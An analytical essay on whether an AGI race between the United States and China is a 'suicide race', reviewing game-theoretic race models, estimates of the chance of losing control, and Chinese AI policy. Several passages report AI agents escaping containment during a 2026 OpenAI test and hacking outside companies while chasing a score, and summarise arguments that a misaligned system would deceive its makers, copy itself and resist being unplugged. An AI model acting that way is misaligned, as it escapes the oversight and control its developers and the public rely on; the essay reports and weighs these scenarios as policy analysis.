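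A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a level of care equal to µ divided by the product of the enmity, e, and the number of teams, or complete safety if the result is more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, both choose a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the danger. Information makes things worse. If the two hostile teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because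 the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is little when the other team is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues model a race to the bottom, not a suicide race. A winner who takes full precautions always succeeds, so there is a real prize, but the teams put it at risk by hurrying. The model supports Tegmark's premise that competition raises p. It can't show whether it would be better if nobody built the AI, because in the model somebody always does.

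*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also assumes that somebody wins. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived drawbacks of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. If the drawbacks outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Cooperating would mean taking a slower route to AGI, which is much less restraint than Tegmark asks for.

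### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, do allow for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and their model is the closest of the three compared here to Tegmark's argument. For the sake of argument, they accept the beliefs of those who advocate racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They then try to show that a race is self-defeating under those assumptions.

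If superintelligence would bring military supremacy, a rival that is falling behind has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader finishes, or to steal the leader's work. For the advantage to be decisive, the technology must improve too fast for others to catch up, which is also when people would find it hardest to control. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a handful of people enough power to overthrow their own democracy. In the game above, the assumption that makes V and L large also makes D large and raises p.

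Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument depends less on a high probability than Tegmark's does, because they also count war and domestic tyranny as ways of losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a partly different list: a rival may overtake the racer, the race may cause a war, or humanity may lose control. Its summary ends with a warning against "a race that all humanity could lose". With the word "could", the warning is weaker and easier to defend than Tegmark's definition of October 2024, in which both sides do lose.

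Katzke and Futerman use an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. If we read their table in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the 2 goes to the state that holds back, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. But their text describes a game in which the racer gets the 2, so they seem to have used the opposite order. On that reading, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

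They conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support a treaty. This follows if the gap between restraint and racing is that wide, but they chose the figure of 10 themselves. They also argue that inspection is feasible. Arms control works best for technology that is easy to tell apart from civilian goods and that the economy does not yet depend on, and they expect a superintelligence project, with its enormous data centres, to meet both conditions. They think a treaty on AI in general would fail, and admit that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites.

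Their own example shows how a state might still choose to race. Suppose the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as extinction whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome will build superintelligence, because 10 per cent is the lower risk. The same state would stop if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, which is what a treaty would have to achieve.

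Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman argue too hastily that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if there is a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political breakdown. A 5 per cent probability is not negligible, but with the payoffs in the table above it leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. For their conclusion to hold, the combined danger has to be too great for the value of winning to justify. It may well be, given how much they count as danger, but they assert this more than they show it.

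### How bad losing control has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out where such a threshold lies, with the algebra in an appendix. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for the moratorium that the paper defends.

In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. Winning by racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, while winning after pausing carries none. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so W measures how much of the prize the winner keeps. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows catastrophe to be far worse than a rival's victory. The other two quantities are the size of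 one state's lead and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead or a burst of speed counts.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing against a rival who has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent if the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Under these conditions, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is the best choice even against a rival who races. Roussel and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold Preemption, the one between the two Trust, and the one above both Safe Harmony. These correspond roughly to the first three columns of the table above. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less tempting when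 it may not work.

A fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the trailing state races because it sees cutting corners as its only chance to win. The two states disagree about which game they are playing, and trust between them would not help.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. If extinction is only ten times as bad as victory is good, a state level with its rival should pause whatever the rival does. The illustration above uses the same ratio and a 15 per cent risk but still gives an assurance game, in which a country facing a racer gets −23.5 if it holds back and −15 if it races.

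The results differ because a pause means something different in each case. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win, with about an 18 per cent chance of beating a racer who is level with it. If both pause, one eventually gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, so the model assumes that time and care can solve the control problem completely. Tegmark's plan for tool AI allows for that, although he wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that there was "no end in sight" to the difficulty of building AGI that people can align or control. If a pause meant giving up superintelligence for good, a state that paused alone would have no chance of beating the racer, and pausing alone would look much less attractive.

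Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium looks limited now, but argue that it is growing because governments and the public see loss of control as an increasingly serious danger. They cite the pause letter, opinion polls and several governments' safety institutes. Most of these examples date from 2023 and 2024. A government can take the danger seriously enough to found an institute and still think the risk is worth taking.

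### When the race has already begun

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, a worse potential disaster gives neither side more reason to stop. A catastrophe would hit the leader and the follower equally, so the harm counts the same against racing and holding back, and cancels out. The second column of the table gives a simple example. Against a rival who races, holding back yields −28 and racing yields −20, and 20 points of the loss in each case come from the risk of disaster. If the disaster were ten times worse, the figures would be −208 and −200, and racing would still be better by 8.

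Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players go ahead even though they expect to lose. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the players still choose to race while more of their races have a negative expected value. He also predicts that smaller accidents will not slow anyone down, since the winner would still get the full prize. Tan and Tegmark both speak of suicide, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions from a shared catastrophe.

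However, Tan assumes the rival is racing. If the rival has stopped, the size of the disaster matters a great deal, since making it ten times worse turns the lone racer's −12 into −192. Tan accepts that the RAND team found cooperation possible when the risk is large enough, but replies that they were modelling the choice before the race begins. The cancellation also requires that a country's restraint does not lower the risk. If a second racer raises p from 20 to 40 per cent, the terms no longer cancel and a country has reason to drop out.

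Tan proposes making the winner share its gains, which would make coming second less frightening and reduce the advantage of racing. He also proposes legal liability for unsafe deployment, which would make finishing first less attractive. No court could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan answers that a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be total, so it has to consider the smaller disasters for which it would have to pay.

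Fudenberg and Koh let the competitors respond to each other during the race, which makes a large difference. Two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop for good, and the danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further. Once the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

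The outcome depends on trust in the same way. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race to ruin in every equilibrium. At moderate levels of trust they may stop at once or race to ruin, and at high levels two rational firms will almost certainly stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because at moderate levels it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

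The finding that visibility can end a race is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger, because the two concern different information. The firms here learn whether a rival has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are, which makes them more desperate when the race is close. A real treaty could have both effects, since inspectors who had to confirm that a laboratory was idle might well discover how advanced it was.

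A second paper two months later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk from running ahead of safety research is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is, as in the first three columns of the table. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

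In this model, the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But they model firms, and a government may want to lead its rival for reasons that have little to do with profit.

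## Whether whoever builds it would lose control

Whether racing makes sense depends heavily on p, the probability that the first to finish loses control of what it has built. Tegmark thinks this is close to certain. His argument, which he spread over *The Hopium Wars* and his statement of November 2024, has five steps:

1. AGI can do AI research. (True by definition.)
2. It can therefore improve and copy itself, much faster than people could improve it. (Empirical.)
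3. Nobody has a trustworthy method of aligning or controlling such a system. (Empirical.)
4. A race leaves no time to find one. (Empirical.)
5. So the first builder loses control.

The first step needs no evidence, because AI research is part of Tegmark's definition of AGI. The next three are empirical claims and could be false. The conclusion also assumes that a system nobody knows how to control will escape control, which is another empirical claim and one Tegmark seldom states separately. Lacking a reliable method does not guarantee failure, since many early aviators landed safely without a reliable method of flying.

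### Whether anyone has a method

Tegmark sees two traditional approaches. One is to control something much cleverer than people, for instance through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program will behave as specified. The other is to give the system good goals and make sure it keeps them while it improves itself far beyond human level. He complains that most alignment research only trains language models not to say harmful things, and compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model connected to long-term memory, databases and other tools, and thinks that research on aligning such hybrids has barely begun.

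In *The Hopium Wars* he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. If a company claimed to be hiding one from competitors, he would conclude that it was lying, since a company that lost the race would still prefer the winner to keep control. This argument is clever, but it overlooks a reason for secrecy raised in the comments. A reader who works full-time on alignment had withheld details of a plan because explaining how to align these hybrids also means explaining how to build them, which might speed up the race.

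This reader would make the system stop before any action with major consequences and compare the likely results with its goals and a written set of ethical principles. The reader would also remind it often that it is a cautious assistant. Another reader, Noosphere89, proposed training a system on large sets of artificial examples of human values before it can fool its evaluators. Tegmark replied that the proposal contained none of the theorems, proofs or quantitative limits on risk that his tool AI plan requires. Noosphere89 granted this but thought that several imperfect layers of protection could justify high confidence without a proof. The first reader still concluded that "It's not clearly a suicide race," while admitting that having a plan is only the start of showing that a system is safe.

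Nobody in that discussion claimed to have a tested method, so Tegmark's third step still describes the present. He has often gone further, saying there was no evidence that AGI is controllable, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which he helped to write, is more measured. It warns that techniques for letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones "might not scale to superhuman systems", and treats this as a research problem. It also points out that people's thinking speed, attention and reliability limit what they could control even in principle.

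*On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers a similar fallback for anyone who cannot prove that control is impossible, a "softer argument" that control may be possible but is very hard. Some parts have to work the first time, as with a space probe, and a powerful search will tend to find whatever loophole the designers have left, as in cryptography. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that control would fail, since engineers have launched space probes that worked.

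### From no method to no control

Rendall and colleagues argue more fully for the missing premise, that whoever builds a superintelligence would lose control of it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for behaving as they want, which tells them little about why it behaves that way. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. Gaining power and resources would help the system achieve any goal, as would staying switched on. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to deceive its makers, copy itself across the internet and persuade people not to unplug it.

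Tegmark usually makes the point with an analogy. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he invited the audience to visit a zoo and ask which species was in the cages. The analogy shows that intelligence confers power, but it works less well for control, because gorillas did not build the first humans, choose their training or test them before releasing them.

The mechanism that Rendall and colleagues describe makes loss of control plausible but not certain, and they say that none of these scenarios is "a foregone conclusion". They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Most respondents thought it less likely than that, and an AI that seeks power may not get it.

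Tegmark's wording varies. He told Democracy Now! that whoever first built superintelligence "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". Later in the interview, describing a world with millions or billions of robots smarter than people, he said "we might lose control". Aguirre is more cautious in his chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, writing that the outcome "depends on many things", including the technology and its developers' choices.

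### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Tegmark and three of his students, proposes measuring p, the probability that superintelligence escapes human control, and calls it the "Compton constant". The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper describes as apocryphal, he and his colleagues estimated before the first atomic test in July 1945 that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was less than 3 in 100,000, and he supported the test on that basis. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, roughly ninety times smaller.

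Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to publish such a number. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. "They have to calculate the percentage." He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and applied it, the results would create political pressure for safety rules.

Tegmark's own estimate is above 90 per cent. PC Gamer, summarising a Guardian report, gave it as 90 per cent and said that he had found it by calculations like Compton's. The main text of the students' paper contains no such calculation. It reports experiments in which weaker language models try to oversee stronger ones in simplified games. Engels and colleagues write that their framework would yield an estimate of p once researchers had applied it in more realistic settings, which they leave to future work. The step from the experiments to 90 per cent is therefore Tegmark's own judgement.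 It assumes that performance in such games is a fair guide to how well people could supervise a superintelligence, that companies will rely on this kind of supervision, and that nobody will find something much better in time.

Compton's colleagues could also work from known physics, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. If a company published its Compton constant today, the figure would be an opinion, however precise it looked. Publishing it might still be useful, because a company that admitted to a 15 per cent chance of losing control would have to explain why it was going ahead.

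Engels and colleagues also acknowledge "a lack of expert consensus" about p. They say that Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, thought p was high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. Five months earlier, Tegmark had accused people who promoted AGI as a boon to national security of flying "in the face of scientific consensus".

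The constant, p, is the probability that one attempt to supervise a superintelligence fails. If such attempts recur at intervals of τ, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still having control after a time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). That probability falls to one half after τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − p), its half-life. With one attempt a year, the half-life is about 69 years if p is 1 per cent, a little over four years if it is 15 per cent, and less than four months if it is 90 per cent. The formula assumes that p stays the same, although it might fall as people learn from experience or rise if each new system is harder to supervise. Still, the formula shows why a low figure for one system would not be very reassuring if companies kept building new ones.

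### Amodei's lower estimate

Engels and colleagues attribute an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent to Amodei, citing a 2023 interview. He and Tegmark agree on a good deal. Tegmark acknowledges in *The Hopium Wars* that supporters of the entente strategy accept that AI cleverer than humans could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control".

Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 15 per cent sees an 85 per cent chance that people keep it, and then it matters enormously which people they are. A dictatorship that controlled a superintelligence might never fall, which would make it almost as final as extinction. Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it. On estimates like these, a rival that controls a superintelligence is a bigger danger than a superintelligence that nobody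 controls. Tegmark's fourth step also applies less well if the coalition has a comfortable lead.

A further comment on the essay expressed the disagreement as one equation. The probability of permanent authoritarianism equals the probability that people keep control of the AI multiplied by the probability of authoritarianism if they do. The two camps may well agree about the second factor but disagree about p, the probability that people lose control. A dictator has to control the AI to use it, so the probability of a permanent human dictatorship cannot exceed 10 per cent if p is 90 per cent, but could be as high as 85 per cent if p is 15 per cent.

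Tegmark replied that even someone who thinks dictatorship far more likely than extinction would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan for keeping control. He said the United States and China should stick to tool AI and go on deterring each other as they do now with nuclear weapons. That is good advice if neither country can build an AGI it controls. But a government that gives its rival an 85 per cent chance of building one has to ask whether its own tools would deter that rival. Tegmark does not answer that question, so his reply works best on people who already share his estimate of p.

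### Building it behind locked doors

Another objection is that a country might build AGI without losing control of it, even if the system proved too dangerous to release. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* described how someone who believed this might reason. A team would build the system in a contained laboratory, where the main risk would be a leak. It would test methods of control and release nothing until it trusted one. If none worked, the team would still have learned how dangerous the system was, and its government could then decide what treaties to seek and what limits to impose on rivals who were close to building their own.

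The reader added that the more dangerous such people believe AGI to be, the more they will spend on obtaining one to study, unless someone convinces them that it would escape from the laboratory. By that logic, Tegmark's warnings could speed up the race he wants to stop.

A reply in the same discussion was that people should work out in advance what something this important will be like and what to do about it, rather than wait to see what they have made. Laboratories would also probably choose cheaper and less cautious forms of containment than the strictest plans require. Rendall and colleagues add that current systems can often tell that someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so good conduct in a laboratory is weaker evidence than it appears. And if a superintelligence could talk people into leaving it plugged in, physical barriers would not help much once anyone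 was listening to it.

A human-level system is easier to contain than a superintelligence, so the objection is stronger against the wording Tegmark has used since October 2024 than against his original sentence about superintelligence.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, escaped containment during an OpenAI test. They got on to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other companies. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the agent had spent four and a half days on its task before working out that the best way to accomplish it was to hack its way out. He called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find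 out how the test scored them.

The incident counts against the view that a leak is the minor risk in an otherwise safe plan, since one of the leading companies could not contain systems well short of superintelligence. It also illustrates the worry about reward, because the agents broke rules in pursuit of a score. But it was not a full loss of control. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it realised what they had done, and Tegmark agreed that the incident itself had caused no enormous harm. OpenAI was also testing the agents' hacking ability, so it had brought out the skills they then used to escape.

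On the other side, developers' own assessments in 2026 rated the risk from misalignment in their models as low. Developers know their models better than outsiders do, but they are assessing their own products, partly with tests that the models may recognise as tests. Even if the ratings are right, they apply, like the July incident, to systems that people can still study and switch off. Neither the ratings nor the incident can show what a system far cleverer than its examiners would do, or whether the safeguards that work on today's models would work on it.

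### Doubts about fast self-improvement

The second step of Tegmark's argument also has critics. Rendall and colleagues believe that self-improving AI could bring very rapid change, but they name David Thorstad and Tom Reed as perhaps the strongest critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion. They also mention the more practical objection that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

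*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) helps clarify the dispute with a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. Progress in the model depends on λ, which measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β, which measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Because AI supplies the labour, capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next so much that capability in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. In reality, it would grow until it hit some limit outside the model. If β is greater, there is no explosion.

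Sceptics in effect assume that β is greater, or that shortages of chips, power and factories will become the main constraint before λ matters. If they are right, researchers might have years to study each generation of systems, and the first country to build AGI would have a much better chance of keeping control of it.

In the model, however, oversight can fall behind capability even if capability never explodes. Oversight grows as developers divert labour to it. With one pair of values that the paper considers, if capability doubled every year, oversight would in the long run double every two years at best. The ratio between the two is only a stand-in for safety, and nobody has measured the values for oversight research. Even so, rejecting the intelligence explosion weakens Tegmark's argument without showing that the first builder would keep control.

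More than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

### How much certainty the wording needs

Few people claim to have a trustworthy method of control today. Tegmark's argument also requires three disputed premises to be true: that self-improvement will be fast, that a race will leave no time to find a method, and that a system without a proven method will escape. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it, should be about 73 per cent sure that the first builder will lose control in this way. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, they would have to be between 96 and 97 per cent sure of each premise. People could also lose control in other ways, for example gradually, so the total risk may be higher. But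 the evidence so far does not justify that much confidence in all three premises, so Tegmark should have kept his "probably".

A weaker claim would be that the chance of losing control is too high to accept. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and his two closest relatives, and any sane passenger would refuse. Regulators set far lower limits. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Even Amodei's estimate is far higher. The weaker claim is as good a reason as the stronger one for governments to forbid companies to build AGI until they can show it is safe, and it doesn't require accepting Tegmark's 90 per cent.

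Häggström's analogy is less effective against the objection about China. His passenger loses only five minutes by refusing the jump, but people who want to race believe that if they refuse, a worse driver will try it with the same passengers. A risk of 10 or 20 per cent may give each country good reason to stop if the other does, but not necessarily to stop alone.

Tegmark told a reader of *The Hopium Wars* that it was "flawed" to think that China or the United States would give up AGI only because of an agreement. He would be right if both governments were convinced that AGI was almost certain to escape control. The unhedged claim therefore lets him leave a treaty until after both countries have stopped. With the weaker claim, he would probably need a treaty from the start.

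## Whether China would also have reason to stop

Tegmark's second premise is that a government that wants to keep its power will not let its own companies build something it cannot control. If he is right, China and the United States each have a selfish reason to stop, and neither has to trust the other. This is why he expects both countries to survive what he calls a suicide race.

### From self-interest to a treaty

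In Lisbon, Tegmark predicted that the two governments would set separate national safety standards, then hold talks, then jointly press other countries to sign a moratorium treaty. According to Web Summit, he expected the talks to begin because both governments would worry that North Korea or some other country might build AGI instead.

The premise is most convincing when applied to private companies, since no government that understood the danger would let a firm take its power away. But a government could also sponsor AGI development itself, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended later that month. A ruler who distrusts companies might take over their project instead of ending it, and would end it only if he expected his own scientists to lose control too.

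North Korea's government also wants to keep its power, so by Tegmark's reasoning it has no more incentive than China to build an AGI it can't control, and nobody should need a treaty to stop it. The treaty makes sense only if some governments will misjudge the danger, gamble on it or fail to police their own territory, and China or the United States could do the same. Policing the rest of the world would also be a large job. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

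### What Beijing says it wants

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter article published the same day as the commission's report, found nothing in the report to support him. The report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. The article recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

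The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an opinion piece for The Wire China, that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Rendall and colleagues quote the conclusion of his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suspect that some of these actors believe the story and others exaggerate it, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

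Chinese official documents largely support this reading. The State Council's 2017 plan, which first alarmed Washington, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Obsolete converts this to about $190 billion and interprets it as an ordinary ambition for industrial growth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) describes the more recent plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and address demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity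 and the internet.

Even the word AGI can mislead. Transformer points out that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide use across society more than a machine that outperforms people. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do say they want AGI, but they have much less money behind them. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state programme would need to do.

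Published plans cannot reveal a secret one, and some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists a 1-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice fits poorly with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument in *Against racing to AGI* that the movement of talent between countries was a sign that no race had begun. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. However, his summary is about AI in general, and two countries can compete hard over AI without either trying to build superintelligence.

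In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They thought China was not obviously acting as if it meant to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They added that Washington had not raced consistently either, since it had let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

These writers draw on one another's work. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the journalist who wrote the Transformer article had co-written a paper with him and based much of the article on it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Still, the documents they describe are public, and those who say that China is racing to superintelligence have produced little contrary evidence.

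The evidence gives Tegmark's premise only limited support. He says that China will hold back for fear of losing control, but most of the reasons in these accounts are different. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. A government that holds back for these reasons might change its mind if chips became plentiful, or if it came to believe, as many people who warn about AGI do, that AGI was near and would decide who dominates the world.

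### Chinese fears about AI

Better evidence for Tegmark's premise comes from Chinese scientists and officials who worry about control. Mark Brakel, then the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, collected some of it in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to beat China to superintelligence. Brakel granted that seeking cooperation would be foolish if China was going to race ahead regardless.

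Brakel mainly cited Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, who has warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. Xue Lan, who leads the state's expert committee on AI governance, and a former president of the technology company Baidu have given the same warning. Xi Jinping sent Yao a letter praising his work in June 2024 and raised AI risk at a meeting of the party's Central Committee in July. On the other side, Brakel named the science minister, Yin Hejun, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI. He judged that the safety-minded side was winning "for now".

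A letter praising a scientist is slight evidence about policy, and all of this dates from 2024. It is also hard to sort people into camps. Brakel counts Zhu among the opponents of restraint, and Zhu does want AGI, but he is not pursuing it the way American companies are. Transformer reports that he doubts ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI would need a body.

Under the heading "China will likely understand its national interest", Brakel makes a different argument from Tegmark's. Like Katzke and Futerman, he warns that rivals may attack before the leader finishes. This usefully adds to Tegmark's argument because it should persuade even someone who expects to control the system. But while it gives Americans a reason not to race, it gives China a reason to start a war rather than to halt its own development.

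Brakel also relied less on self-interest than Tegmark did. He wanted Western governments to use two coming summits to keep China involved and strengthen the cautious side in Beijing, which implies that the cautious side could lose. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open a channel for talks on AI, a year before Tegmark predicted in Lisbon that talks would follow national standards.

### Doubt, confidence and cheating

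A government might not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. An official who thinks this way has no reason to race to AGI or to forbid it, so companies could build it without any government deciding that they should.

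Other governments might see the danger and accept it. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead could make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China would have to wait patiently while this happened, and that American leaders would have to want to use the lead for safety, which the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead. A one-step advantage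 in capability may not be enough for domination, and a rival can catch up by stealing the model. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers.

A lead could be worth having even if it never brought domination, since it might improve a country's economy, weapons and bargaining position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum exclude this case by definition, saying that a race needs a finishing line and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. That is a fair use of the word, but countries competing for ordinary advantages could still end up building AGI, and arguments against racing for domination would not stop them.

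According to Tegmark's argument, a country that cheated on an agreement to stop by secretly building an uncontrollable AGI would only harm itself. But a government that expects to keep control of its AGI has strong reason to cheat, and its rival, knowing this, has reason not to stop.

*Against racing to AGI* takes the problem more seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider international cooperation essential, but admit that if nations cannot agree and AGI would bring domination, racing "seems like one of the few options" they have for protecting themselves. Their final payoff table describes an assurance game in which each country gets 5 if neither races, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its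 rival less likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would use inspections to build confidence and penalties to deter cheating. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think large data centres are fairly easy to monitor. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, though, and researchers are still working on methods that would reveal only whether a country is complying. Penalties are harder, because they would have to be severe enough to outweigh the prospect of world domination and might have to apply to quite small violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know of few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions.

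Rendall and colleagues expect inspection to get harder as better algorithms reduce the hardware developers need, and they put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to pass on any alignment method that works. Like Tegmark's argument, this relies on self-interest, and it requires neither inspections nor trust. Sharing safety research would make superintelligence safer to build, but it would not give anyone a reason to stop building it.

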